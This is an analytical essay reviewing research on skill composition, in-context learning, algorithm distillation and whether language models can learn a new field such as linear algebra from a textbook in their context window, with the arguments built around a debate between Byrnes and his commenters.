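If choosing and combining skills is an ability of its own, practice combining some skills should help models combine others. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, a follow-up to Skill-Mix. They trained two small models on about 14,000 short texts by GPT-4. Some texts used a single skill, and the rest combined two or three literary or rhetorical skills. They then asked the models to combine skills from other categories, such as logic and common sense, which none of these texts had combined.

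With three skills, LLaMA-2-13B improved from 4% to 37% and Mistral-7B from 8% to 49%. These gains came from practice at combining skills, not just from getting better at each one. The single-skill texts also covered the test skills, but when Zhao and colleagues trained LLaMA on those texts alone, its score on single skills rose from 46% to 87% while its score on combinations of three stayed at 5%. The researchers call what the models gained from combining skills a "meta-skill". It didn't extend very far, since LLaMA still scored only 2% with five skills.

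*Skill-Mix* doesn't test the order of steps, but *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes a similar result for "routing", meaning which intermediate results a model reuses in later steps. When the researchers removed one kind of routing from a model's reinforcement learning (RL), the model did worse on new problems that needed it. Putting back exercises that used this routing largely restored its performance, and short exercises helped more than long ones. They conclude that a model needs to practise combining skills as well as know them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that RL is better at producing new combinations when the model already has the separate skills.

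Byrnes's hundred-year reader has every concept and technique that METR's tasks require. These studies suggest that the reader also needs to know when to use each one, and that reading about the techniques one by one may not teach this. So an agent that "only" recombines what it knows may be using an ability that took a lot of training to acquire.

Byrnes can again reply that the practice came before the task. He is probably right about general habits, such as reproducing a fault before trying to fix it. In most of the experiments where models got better at combining things, the improvement came from training that changed their weights. Liu and colleagues improved results by changing the examples in the prompt, but the researchers did the matching. None of these experiments shows an agent learning to choose better during a day's work.

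However, some of this knowledge can only come from the project. Suppose the web shop keeps charging wrong totals, and there are twenty familiar causes to check, such as rounding errors or outdated tax tables. A programmer new to the shop might take two hours to find the first fault. After finding eight more, they know that the discount code is usually to blame and the tax tables almost never are, and they find the tenth in ten minutes. Byrnes could call each diagnosis recombination, because it uses only ideas the programmer had on the first morning, but that wouldn't explain why the tenth was so much faster.

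## How a model with fixed weights adapts to what it reads

An agent with the web shop's first nine billing diagnoses in its context window could go straight to the discount code, much as the programmer did. Its weights haven't changed, so the difference must come from what they compute when the diagnoses are part of the input. Researchers call this in-context learning and have two main explanations for it. One is that the text leads the model to apply particular knowledge it already has from training. The other is that the model's layers derive something new from the examples, which the model hadn't learned in training.

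### Picking out a task the model already knows

Xie and colleagues gave the best-known version of the first account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). Most documents keep to one subject and style, so a model in pretraining predicts the later parts better if it works out early on what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues argue that a prompt full of examples sets off the same inference:

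p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all the tasks the model knows. Each task votes for an answer, and its vote counts in proportion to how probable the task is, given the prompt. Bayes' rule supplies that probability:

p(task | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | task) × p(task)

A task gains weight if it makes the text in the prompt likely, and if it was common to begin with.

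Suppose the times in the web shop's order log are not labeled as local or UTC, the international reference time. The model starts 90% confident in UTC because most logs use it. But the orders were placed around lunchtime if the times are local and in the middle of the night if they are UTC, so each order is four times as likely under local time. After two orders the model should be 64% confident in local time, and after three, 88%. It can now read the log correctly without having learned any new concept of time.

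Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text in which every document followed one hidden theme. The models could then pick up a task from a string of examples, even though no training document looked like that. So ordinary text prediction can produce this behaviour, but the result doesn't show whether large language models do anything beyond it. Byrnes's objection that the right hypothesis may lie outside the model's space also applies to this account.

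### Working something out from the examples

Von Oswald and colleagues gave the second account in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022). They showed that an attention layer with fixed weights can get the same result as one step of gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's weights in training.

Suppose the shop charges a fixed fee per kilo. A 1-kilo parcel cost $3 and a 2-kilo parcel cost $6, and the model has to predict the fee for 4 kilos. Gradient descent would start with a guess of w = 0 dollars per kilo and repeatedly correct it:

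w ← w + η × Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the weight of each parcel, yᵢ is its fee, and η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, the first step gives w = 0.1 × (3×1 + 6×2) = 1.5 and a prediction of $6 for the new parcel. The second step gives 2.25 and a prediction of $9, and the third gives 2.625 and $10.50. The predictions approach the right answer, $12.

To get the same result from an attention layer, let each old parcel's weight be its key and its fee be its value, and let the new parcel's weight be the query. If the layer measures a match by multiplying query and key, its output is:

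0.1 × [3 × (1×4) + 6 × (2×4)] = 0.1 × 60 = 6

This is exactly the prediction after one step of gradient descent. A second layer can subtract what the first already predicts and take another step, so a model with more layers can take more steps in a single forward pass.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained a one-layer model on random problems of this kind, it arrived at nearly the same computation they had built by hand. But they used a simplified form of attention and trained only on such problems, so a language model trained on text may do something much messier.

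The two accounts also overlap. A Bayesian learner whose list of tasks included every possible fee per kilo would also find $3. It would start with the idea that the fee is proportional to weight and get the number from the parcels. Whether that is recognising or learning depends on whether one counts each possible fee as a separate task. Byrnes, citing von Oswald and colleagues, concedes that in-context learning can imitate a small number of real weight updates.

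### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

The accounts predict different results when the examples have wrong answers. For instance, a model might be given several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and asked to label another. Scrambling the labels should do little harm if the model uses the examples only to identify the task as judging sentiment, but should ruin its performance if it works out the rule from them.

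In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues found that giving the examples random labels barely hurt performance in any of 12 models, including GPT-3. This was strong evidence that models of the time used the examples to recognize a task they already knew. A year later, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues consistently swapped the labels, so that good reviews were labeled "negative". Small models mostly ignored the swap and kept to the labels' usual meaning, while large models could follow the examples instead.

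In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), Pan and colleagues measured task recognition and task learning separately, using classification tasks with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. To measure task recognition, they gave the examples random labels, so the examples showed the kind of task but not which label was right for each input. To measure task learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols used consistently, so the model could learn which symbol stood for which class only from the examples. Task recognition alone gave results well above chance, but only task learning improved with larger models and more examples.

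So recognition alone can't explain the adaptation, at least in large models. But the "task learning" in this experiment is fairly limited. A model that can already tell praise from complaint only has to discover that praise is called "@" here, which Fodor would say is only finding out a local name. A harder test would use rules that don't match any category the model is likely to have stored.

### Rules drawn at random

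In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) chose such rules at random. Each rule is a machine with three states that reads a string of the letters a, b and c, changes state with each letter, and outputs 1 or 0 depending on its state. A simple rule of this general kind outputs 1 whenever the number of a's so far is even, so "abca" gives 0, 0, 0, 1. In one task, a model gets 30 letters with the outputs for the first 29 and must predict the last output. In another, it gets 30 strings that a machine accepts and must complete a new one.

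For comparison, Gupta and colleagues used n-gram models, which only match short stretches of text. If the record ends in "1a0a", a 5-gram model searches for those four symbols earlier in the record and copies whatever usually followed them. If it finds no match, it tries a shorter stretch. This method has no access to the machine's hidden state, so even with longer stretches it can't solve every such problem.

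Gupta and colleagues tested 25 language models, up to GPT-5, with and without a chain of thought, and the n-gram models still beat all of them. They conclude that in-context learning picks up some signal from examples but can't match even very primitive forms of learning.

The architecture doesn't seem to explain this poor result. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work by Akyürek and others, in which transformers (the kind of network behind language models) trained specifically on strings from machines with 4 to 12 states did better than n-gram models. So a network with fixed weights can carry out a good procedure for learning such rules if its training taught it one. Pretraining on ordinary text apparently hadn't done that. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and later models may do better. There are only 78,786 of these machines, so an agent that knew what kind of rule to expect and could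 run code might check them all.

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), de Wynter argues that in-context learning counts as learning under a standard mathematical definition. In a large set of experiments designed to account for memorisation and prompt wording, he finds that models learn from examples, but that their accuracy differs a lot between tasks that are formally alike. He takes this as a sign that they rely on regularities in the prompt and won't generalise reliably to new tasks.

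*RELIC*, published by Petty, Hu and colleagues in July 2026, tests models on rules they don't have to infer. The prompt states all the rules of a made-up grammar, and the model has to decide whether the grammar can produce a given string of up to 50 symbols. Models that OpenAI offered in spring 2025, including o3, did well on small grammars but fell to nearly chance on grammars with hundreds of rules. Checking a string against a large grammar takes many steps, but as the problems got harder, the models wrote shorter chains of thought and went from carrying out a proper method to guessing, which Petty and colleagues call "quiet quitting". This is more a failure of sustained effort than of learning, since an agent could avoid it by writing a standard parsing program, using a method learned in pretraining.

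### Copying what a learner did

None of these tests runs for anything like the millions of steps that Byrnes has in mind. His Breakout program is a deep Q network, which estimates, for each possible move, how much reward will follow in total. After every move it compares its estimate with what happened and adjusts its weights so that

Q(s, a) moves towards r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the estimate for move a in situation s, r is the reward just received, and s′ is the new situation, for which the update uses the highest estimate among the available moves. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because each estimate depends on the estimates for later situations, knowledge about the end of a game gradually spreads back to its beginning, and every update builds on the ones before.

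Byrnes compares two ways to imitate this network as it improves. The first is an ideal predictor, known as Solomonoff induction, which searches every procedure a computer could carry out. With enough data it would find the deep Q network itself, including its rule for changing weights, and would then keep improving just as the network does, but it needs an imaginary computer of unlimited power. The second is a transformer, which is limited to the closest match to the network's behaviour among the things a trained transformer can compute. Byrnes sees no reason why that match should contain a second learning algorithm with its own adjustable weights, and he says that adding 10,000 forward passes of chain of thought would make no difference.

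One commenter replied that the imitator needs only an approximate rule, and that a very large network might have room to run a small network inside it. Another pointed out that learning algorithms apply the same short rule repeatedly, so a network that carries a memory from step to step might learn the rule from enough examples and then keep applying it. Byrnes accepts that a memory of a billion numbers could in principle serve as another network's billion weights. But he has "a rather strong belief" that training would never produce such an arrangement in practice, or that running it would take far too much computation. He may be right, but he doesn't prove it, and the objectors haven't built a network that works this way.

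The answer probably depends on how much the learner being copied has to remember. Consider a gambler facing ten slot machines with unknown odds. A well-known method called UCB always picks the machine with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of plays and n is the number of plays on that machine. The second term favours machines the gambler has hardly tried. UCB needs to remember only an average and a count for each machine, and a transformer can recover all of these from the record in its window. One commenter trained a small network with a running memory to imitate UCB over 50 plays, and reported that it went on learning correctly up to the 100th. For a learner this simple, then, copying how it learns looks quite feasible. A deep Q network changes its whole set of weights, and the record of its moves doesn't show them.

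### Algorithm distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind made the best-known attempt to train a model to imitate a learner, in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They first trained ordinary reinforcement learning programs from scratch on many separate tasks and recorded all their observations, actions and rewards. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from the preceding stretch of this history. If the stretch covers several attempts at a task, the later attempts are usually better than the earlier ones, so the transformer has to account for the improvement to predict accurately.

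In one environment, Dark Room, an agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid and gets a reward when it stands on a goal square. Its input includes its own position but not the goal's. After 20 steps, it starts again from the centre with the goal in the same place. A harder version hides a key and a door, so there are 81² = 6,561 possible tasks, of which fewer than 2,000 appeared in training.

With its weights fixed, the transformer started poorly on new tasks but improved over repeated attempts to nearly the best possible performance. It needed a context window covering two to four attempts to do this. A second transformer, trained only on experts' moves, mostly failed to improve. The first transformer also needed much less experience than the programs it had imitated, though those programs ended up slightly better.

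*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* offers a much simpler explanation for this result, which otherwise seems to refute Byrnes directly. The Dark Room tasks differ only in the location of the goal, so one successful attempt in the window shows where the goal is. A transformer can do very well by wandering until it gets a reward and then going back to the same place. Under this explanation, the expert-trained transformer would still fail, because its training data contained no unrewarded attempts and it had therefore not learned to change its behaviour after one.

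The simple rule fits the results well, but the critic describes the critique as quick and hadn't looked inside the transformer to check. Laskin and colleagues also tested slot machines, where the good machines were mostly odd-numbered in training and mostly even-numbered in the test. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB, so it hadn't just memorised which machines pay. But the rule "stay with what paid" could also explain much of that result. The critic would be convinced by an agent that trained only on Dark Room and then learned, in its context window, to collect keys and unlock boxes.

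The transformer's speed is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the original programs learned from 100 copies exploring at once, and the transformer imitated single copies, each of which had needed only a fraction of the total experience. In another experiment, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt in the history, so the transformer was trained on a record of learning that was ten times as fast. Byrnes compares this kind of result to watching a friend spend an hour working out how to beat an opponent in a video game, then using the same strategy to win in five minutes. The viewer has learned how to beat that opponent but may not have become any better at learning.

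### Does the imitator go beyond its teacher?

Byrnes's test would show whether an imitator has copied how its teacher learns or only what the teacher did. The imitator trains on a recording that stops well before the teacher reaches its best play, then runs in the same environment. The teacher would have kept improving after the recording ended. If the imitator also keeps improving, and finds strategies that appear nowhere in its data, it has copied how the teacher learns. If it levels off near the best play it was shown, it has not.

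Laskin and colleagues couldn't settle this with their experiments, because they trained the original programs until they had found the best strategy. That left the transformer almost no room to improve on them.

Commenters offered Byrnes several later papers. One commenter claimed that a graph in a paper on general-purpose in-context learning agents showed an imitator performing far better than its teacher. Byrnes answered that the graph showed only the first 31 of the teacher's attempts, while the imitator had probably trained on many more. The commenter agreed that they had misread the graph but still thought, though less confidently, that the paper's results on unfamiliar tasks might show real learning. They also mentioned OmniRL, a system trained on large numbers of randomly generated tasks. It adapts to tasks of a new kind, but by their account it doesn't outperform good programs trained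 for those tasks.

Another commenter raised *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), in which Beaussant and Mounsif replaced the transformer with Mamba, a type of network that condenses what it has read into a running memory, so the computation it needs grows much more slowly as the history gets longer. The tasks involved simulated robots, such as an arm that had to find an invisible target and a running robot that had to find out what speed to keep. Mamba did better than a transformer of similar size on all four tasks, and the more complex tasks seemed to need longer histories. Byrnes wasn't persuaded, because none of the learning curves showed the imitator doing better than the teacher had done in the history it saw. He also thinks that researchers who had seen an imitator invent a new strategy would have said so in their paper's title. That is a reasonable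 guess, but by his own account he had read only three papers in the field when he dismissed it.

Later work has focused on making the method practical. *Vintix* (2025) avoids the work of recording real learners by adding random errors to a skilled program's moves, which produces what looks like a learning history. This makes Byrnes's distinction harder to ignore, because an imitator can apparently pick up the habit of improving from a record in which no learning took place. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) identifies a different problem. A fixed-length context window drops early experience, which makes decisions inconsistent when that experience matters later.

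In the proposed test, an imitator could score higher than anything in its data without having discovered a strategy, because it could leave out the many random moves that a teacher makes to explore while still learning. A fair comparison would therefore also run the teacher past the cut-off and check whether the imitator improves by a similar amount. The test would also need to define what counts as an imitator. *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant that also predicts how its surroundings will respond to each move, so that it can try out moves in simulation before making them. This variant is especially helpful when the teacher plays badly. If it passed the test, Byrnes could attribute its success to the planning rather than the imitation.

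The test is also weaker evidence about current agents than about pure imitators. Agents are trained partly by reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for adapting within a long attempt even if nobody has demonstrated how. Byrnes thinks the same limit applies to agents, and says no kind of training can teach a model with fixed weights to keep learning on a large scale. He bases this broader claim mostly on how much computation it takes to run one learning algorithm inside another, and on how little a model can compute in a single forward pass when all the ideas in its context window are new.

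### What both sides accept

Both sides of the argument over algorithm distillation agree that a model that follows swapped labels, or predicts a fee from two parcels, isn't reciting its training data. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) points out that models also adapt to instructions and other cues, so labelled examples are only one case. According to the survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), the same kind of model can lean towards memorising, identifying a familiar system, or learning in context, depending on its training data and the examples it is given.

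Byrnes and his main opponent in the discussion agree that current models can do at most a little learning in which each step builds on the last. They disagree about how many such steps a model could ever take in a row before it goes wrong. An agent tracking down billing faults needs very few, because each diagnosis only changes how likely it considers each of the causes it already knows. Nobody has counted how many such steps most eight-hour tasks need.

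## Whether a textbook in the context window can teach a new field

An agent that tracks down billing faults already has every concept it needs. In the comments under his essay, Byrnes proposes an experiment to test a model that lacks the concepts its task requires. Researchers would train a language model on text from before linear algebra existed, or on modern text carefully stripped of the subject and everything that depends on it. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask tricky questions that the textbooks don't answer, so that the model has to build on the books' ideas. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

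Linear algebra deals with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one vector into another. For example, one matrix turns (x, y) into (2x + y, x + 2y). It triples (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Both are eigenvectors of the matrix, which means it only multiplies them by a number. Eigenvectors let you apply the matrix 100 times to (2, 0) without doing all 100 steps. Since (2, 0) is (1, 1) + (1, −1), the answer is (3¹⁰⁰ + 1, 3¹⁰⁰ − 1). A reader can't understand the definition without knowing what a matrix does to a vector, and the shortcut also requires the idea of splitting (2, 0) into eigenvectors.

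Byrnes chose the subject because its concepts depend heavily on one another. Almost any sentence in its textbooks connects two of these concepts, so someone who knows neither can't understand the sentence.

### Grog's database

A commenter thought that an agent with a database was already learning continually. In reply, Byrnes used the example of Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who is asked to invent a cheaper lidar. Grog's database might include an entry from an American laser safety standard that gives the most reflected energy a person can safely look at from 20 centimetres, for pulses of a certain length. Grog would have to ask what a laser is, what a pulse is and what "ns" stands for, and every answer would raise more questions. Lidar engineers keep this standard within reach too, but they spent years learning optics first.

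The commenter objected that models aren't much like Grog, because they have a foundation of understanding and he has none. Byrnes answered that Grog understands some things, such as how objects move and fall, and that models understand many more, including lasers. But neither understands a science that nobody has invented yet. If the commenter slept until 2100 and woke with a database of that century's textbooks, they would be as helpless as Grog until they had studied them.

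This is a good argument against databases, but the model in the linear-algebra experiment has the whole book in its context window, and Grog doesn't. Another commenter found that Claude learned material about as well as a person would when they pasted documents into its window one after another, but was as incompetent as someone who owns a book and hasn't read it when the documents were merely available. The commenter asked why going through 1,000 textbooks in one context window couldn't be equivalent to Grog's years of study.

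### One forward pass at a time

Byrnes's answer is that a model never gets to study, because it meets the book afresh for every token it writes. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. A concept such as the eigenvector rests on other concepts, and a reader has to understand those first.
2. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can only build on the ones before it.
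3. The weights contain nothing about linear algebra. To choose its next token sensibly, the model has to work out the whole stack of concepts from the text within one pass.
4. The stack takes more consecutive steps than the pass has layers, so the model writes a token without having understood the subject.
5. The next pass uses the same weights and the same number of layers. The text is one token longer and just as unintelligible as before.

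A longer book doesn't help with the second step, because the model processes the book's tokens in parallel. More text gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers. Information also moves only from lower layers to higher ones. For example, what layer 7 computes at the 12th token is available at the 72nd token from layer 8 onwards, but not at layer 4.

Byrnes sees the chain of thought as equivalent to more pages of the textbook. He would expect the same failure if the window also held the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who developed much of the subject in the 19th century. He compares the model with a woman who has the textbooks, a notepad and a few weeks. She begins to understand sentences that once meant nothing to her, because her brain has been changing as she studies. If she could send her notes back in time, he says, they wouldn't help her earlier self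 much, and she would still need weeks of study.

He may be underrating notes here. A textbook is a set of notes written by people who understand a subject for people who don't yet, and it saves them a lot of work. Students now learn in a term what took the mathematicians of Cayley's time decades. They still need weeks of study, but how many depends a lot on how good the notes are.

### The replies

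Byrnes's main opponent in this discussion disputed the fifth step. A token comes out of the last layer and goes back in at the first, so writing lets late results reach early layers. A model that has worked out what a matrix is could write an explanation. In later passes, the early layers would read it and quickly form a rich representation of the concept, which would stay in the KV cache. The opponent saw no difference in principle between this and changing the weights, since both alter what the model computes when it reads the next token.

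Byrnes replied that the textbook in the context window probably already explains that a matrix is a transformation, and questioned why a model that couldn't use the mathematician's explanation would do better with its own.

The opponent answered that a model might learn to write explanations for itself. RL could reward it for finding explanations that its own early layers can process easily, such as analogies to things it already knows well. It could write several attempts and let later passes use whichever works. It could also learn to detect when it hasn't understood something and look for a better explanation. The opponent conceded that RL is an inefficient way to produce these abilities and that pretraining may not produce them at all. By the end of the exchange, they were somewhat less confident that a suitable text exists, but still found it plausible for near-future models.

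*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that takes a similar view, proposes a way to train for this. The reward would combine the scores of several models with a small penalty for the length of the memories, so training would favour short, useful notes. A model could also learn to edit its notes and delete what is wrong. The essay doesn't test the proposal, but AI companies already have most of what it needs.

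The opponent also thought linear algebra might be a harder test than necessary, because AI research already has well-developed concepts from statistics, computer science and machine learning, and many improvements may need little beyond them. Models could then automate AI research and still fail Byrnes's experiment. This possibility matters for forecasting, but it doesn't help decide whether a model can learn a new field.

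Another participant, who found Byrnes's argument fairly convincing, imagined a small design change that would let the first layer directly receive what the last layer had computed for the previous token. A sceptic would say that the new concepts are still meaningless to the first layer's weights. An optimist would answer that these weights don't need to contain any knowledge of linear algebra, only a procedure for learning, because that knowledge can be in the activations. The optimist seems right, since a brain's rules for changing its connections don't contain any linear algebra either. The participant then pointed out that if this change would be enough, chains of thought might be enough too, since they also carry results from the top of the model to the bottom.

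But they carry much less. Some skills also can't usefully be written down. Someone in a related discussion gave the example of chess, where a model can learn the rules from its context window but can't become a world-class player from it.

### Counting the steps and the bits

A model with 100 layers can carry out 100 consecutive steps in one forward pass, however long the textbook is. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and each pass depends on the token before, it gets up to 100 × 10,000 steps, or a million. In general, L layers and T tokens allow about L × T consecutive steps. The number of steps therefore can't be what stops a model from learning a new field from a textbook, provided it is allowed to write out its reasoning.

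The limit on what one pass can tell the next is tighter. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits

If each layer describes a token with 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, the last layer holds 160,000 bits, nearly 10,000 times the 17 bits that the token can convey. In practice the token conveys less, because much of any text is predictable. At a perplexity of 8, it conveys about 3 bits.

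This limit is easy to overstate. The KV cache keeps what each layer computed at earlier tokens at full width, and higher layers can use it in every later pass. Only the path back to the early layers, which runs through the sampled tokens, is narrow, and useful messages can be short. A definition of an eigenvector fits into about 20 tokens, or at most 340 bits. Students also learn from books that convey only a few bits per word.

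How much a model can do with a definition after reading it matters more. Suppose it needs k layers to turn a well-written explanation of one new concept into something that higher layers can use. If d new concepts each build on the one before, the model needs about k × d layers before it can start using the last one. A 100-layer model for which k is 10 could handle nine such concepts and have ten layers left for the question. If k is 30, it could handle only three with the same ten layers left.

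Byrnes's argument then depends on the claim that k × d is larger than L for linear algebra, whatever text is in the model's context window. Nobody has measured k. Balesni and colleagues found that models can combine two made-up facts from the same prompt without writing out the steps, but a fact about someone's spouse is much simpler than a mathematical concept.

A model could also make the stack shorter by writing definitions out in full. An eigenvector of the matrix above is a pair of numbers x and y, not both zero, for which 2x + y is the same multiple of x as x + 2y is of y. That definition requires school algebra but not the concept of a matrix. However, definitions written this way quickly get long. If every definition uses two concepts from the level below, a statement eight levels up expands into 2⁸, or 256, pieces, which fit in a million-token window. At 20 levels there are more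 than a million pieces, which is too many. Mathematicians introduce concepts largely to avoid this expansion, and a model that has to keep writing them out will probably have trouble choosing which question to pursue next.

Byrnes's claim about a single forward pass is well supported, because the model's design limits the number of consecutive steps. His argument is weakest at the fourth step, where he extends the claim to every possible text. He concedes that a model could in principle carry out any computation by following written rules it doesn't understand, so the extended claim is about what is realistic and needs evidence.

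He offers some evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, which would be odd if models could pick up concepts as they worked. People doing very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas. Models also do worst in unusual private codebases. This evidence would fit equally well if models could learn new concepts from their context window, but slowly and unreliably. His opponent is guessing too, because nobody has shown that reinforcement learning would find the right explanations.

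### Python for a model from 1930

According to Byrnes, nobody has run the linear-algebra experiment. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) made the best-known attempt at something like it. In *Introducing talkie*, they describe training a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents, scientific journals and court decisions. This text should contain nothing about digital computers, so they tested whether the model could learn to program from examples.

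Levine and colleagues trained a series of these "vintage" models with increasing amounts of computation, and paired each with a modern model of the same design trained on web pages. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that each describe what a function should do. Every model got a few randomly chosen Python functions in its context window as examples. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. This is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100.

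The vintage models still did far worse than the modern ones. Levine and colleagues describe the vintage models as improving slowly but steadily with size, on a chart whose scale ends at 25%. Every correct solution was either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

In the best example from Levine and colleagues, the model is given a function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task of writing one that decodes it. The model copied the function and changed one plus sign to a minus. They think this suggests that it understood inverse functions.

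It may well have, but people in 1930 knew about ciphers and knew that subtraction undoes addition. The model applied an old idea in a notation it had just met, which is more impressive than copying but much less impressive than learning a new field. With 100 attempts, it also had plenty of chances to change the right character by luck. The test also differs greatly from the linear-algebra case, because the prompt had examples but no textbook, and the problems the model solved didn't need several new concepts that build on one another.

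The failures are weak evidence for Byrnes's view too, because talkie is a weak model in general. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that the version tuned for conversation struggled even with fill-in-the-blank questions. Part of the problem is that most of the old books were transcribed by machines, which made many errors. Levine and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The team planned a model at the level of GPT-3 for the summer of 2026, and thought they could find enough old text for one like the original ChatGPT. Both would still be far behind the models people are arguing about.

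Willison's (2026) blog post *Introducing talkie*, which shares its title with the report, gives an example of how talkie responds to an unfamiliar, unexplained term. Willison asked for an SVG, a picture written as code, of a pelican riding a bicycle. The model replied that one had been "generated in 1860" and that pelicans sometimes fish on horseback on the banks of the Rhine.

Training on code, which changes the weights, had a much larger effect. *talkie-1930-coder* took the same model and trained it further on 100,000 records of an agent fixing software faults. Over five runs on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the resulting model fixed an average of 20, or 4.5%. That is a poor score by current standards, but the tasks are real bugs in real projects, while the original model had managed one-line functions. Byrnes would expect this contrast. It isn't a fair comparison of the two ways to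 learn, though, because no context window could hold 100,000 such records, and the training also taught the model how to work as an agent.

### Other models with early cut-offs

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several of these models on text from before and after their cut-off dates. The table's last column shows how many more bits per byte (a measure of loss) each base model needed for the later text.

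| Model | Trained on text up to | Weights | Increase for later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 41% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 30% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 40% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 340 million | 35% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 19% |

For Llama 3.1, a modern model, the increase is 42% at its 2023 cut-off. Later text is therefore harder for all of these models to predict, as expected, but this doesn't measure whether they could learn from it. None of the cut-offs would suit Byrnes's experiment either, because Cayley published his memoir on matrices in 1858 and physicists were using matrices to describe atoms by 1930.

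Later knowledge also gets into the training data by accident. A library may have the wrong date for a book, or an old book may have a modern introduction. An earlier, smaller talkie could name several of Franklin Roosevelt's laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version has some knowledge of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Linear algebra would be even harder to keep out, because it appears in physics, statistics, economics and computer graphics, often under other names.

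Most of the interest in these models comes from a different challenge, posed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model with only the knowledge of 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report that relays an article in *Nature*, describes a similar attempt by the independent researcher Michael Hla. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900, then described observations to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that later led Einstein towards general relativity. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it didn't get any further with this. It mostly failed, producing plausible phrases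 in the style of old physics books.

Hla's test is harder than Byrnes's, because Hla's model had to invent the theory, whereas Byrnes would give the model a textbook. A model that fails to discover relativity might still be able to learn it. Putting a relativity textbook in the same model's context window and asking new questions about it would be much closer to Byrnes's linear-algebra experiment, though a model this small would probably have trouble with any textbook.

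*Nothing from Something* (2026) held digits out of the training of small models built like GPT-2 and tested whether the models could discover zero. Models pretrained on ordinary language learned new mathematical concepts faster, perhaps because they had picked up something useful from words like "nothing", though the study doesn't settle this. Zero is also harder to infer from neighbouring digits than most digits are, because digits in the middle of the range have more close neighbours in the model's internal representation. Of these experiments, this one is closest to Byrnes's in subject matter. But zero is a single concept rather than a web of them, and the models apparently learned it through training, so the result isn't evidence about what a textbook in the context window can do.

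Training doesn't guarantee that a model acquires the right concept, either. 张 also describes work by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues, who trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all followed Newton's laws. The model learned something from them, but it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. Byrnes says that a model's understanding has to be in its weights. This model's weights were fully trained, but it still hadn't found the one law that explains all the systems.

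### A language from one grammar book

Some experiments on rare languages have put a textbook in the context window. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested models on Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesian New Guinea and hardly appears on the web. The researchers gave models a word list, a set of translated sentences and material from a linguist's grammar, then asked them to translate new sentences. One of the researchers, who didn't know Kalamang, learned it from the same materials for comparison.

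Each translation received a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short strings of characters it shared with a correct version. From Kalamang to English, the best model scored 44.7 and the human learner 51.6. From English to Kalamang, the best model scored 45.8 and the human learner 57.0. The following year, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could hold the whole grammar, translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner.

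*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested the grammar book's explanations and its translated example sentences separately to see which helped the model. Almost all the improvement came from the examples, and the explanations added very little. The same was true for Nepali and Guarani. An ordinary translation model trained on the example sentences also did about as well as a language model given the book.

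The model had therefore used the book mainly as a phrasebook. That fits Byrnes's view that explaining unfamiliar ideas does nothing for a model that doesn't already have those ideas. But the models already knew the terms this grammar uses, such as "verb" and "suffix", so they neglected explanations they should have been able to follow. Perhaps examples are more useful for translating, especially when the score rewards getting the words right. Aycock and colleagues found that information about grammar helped more in tasks about grammar, such as judging whether a sentence is correct.

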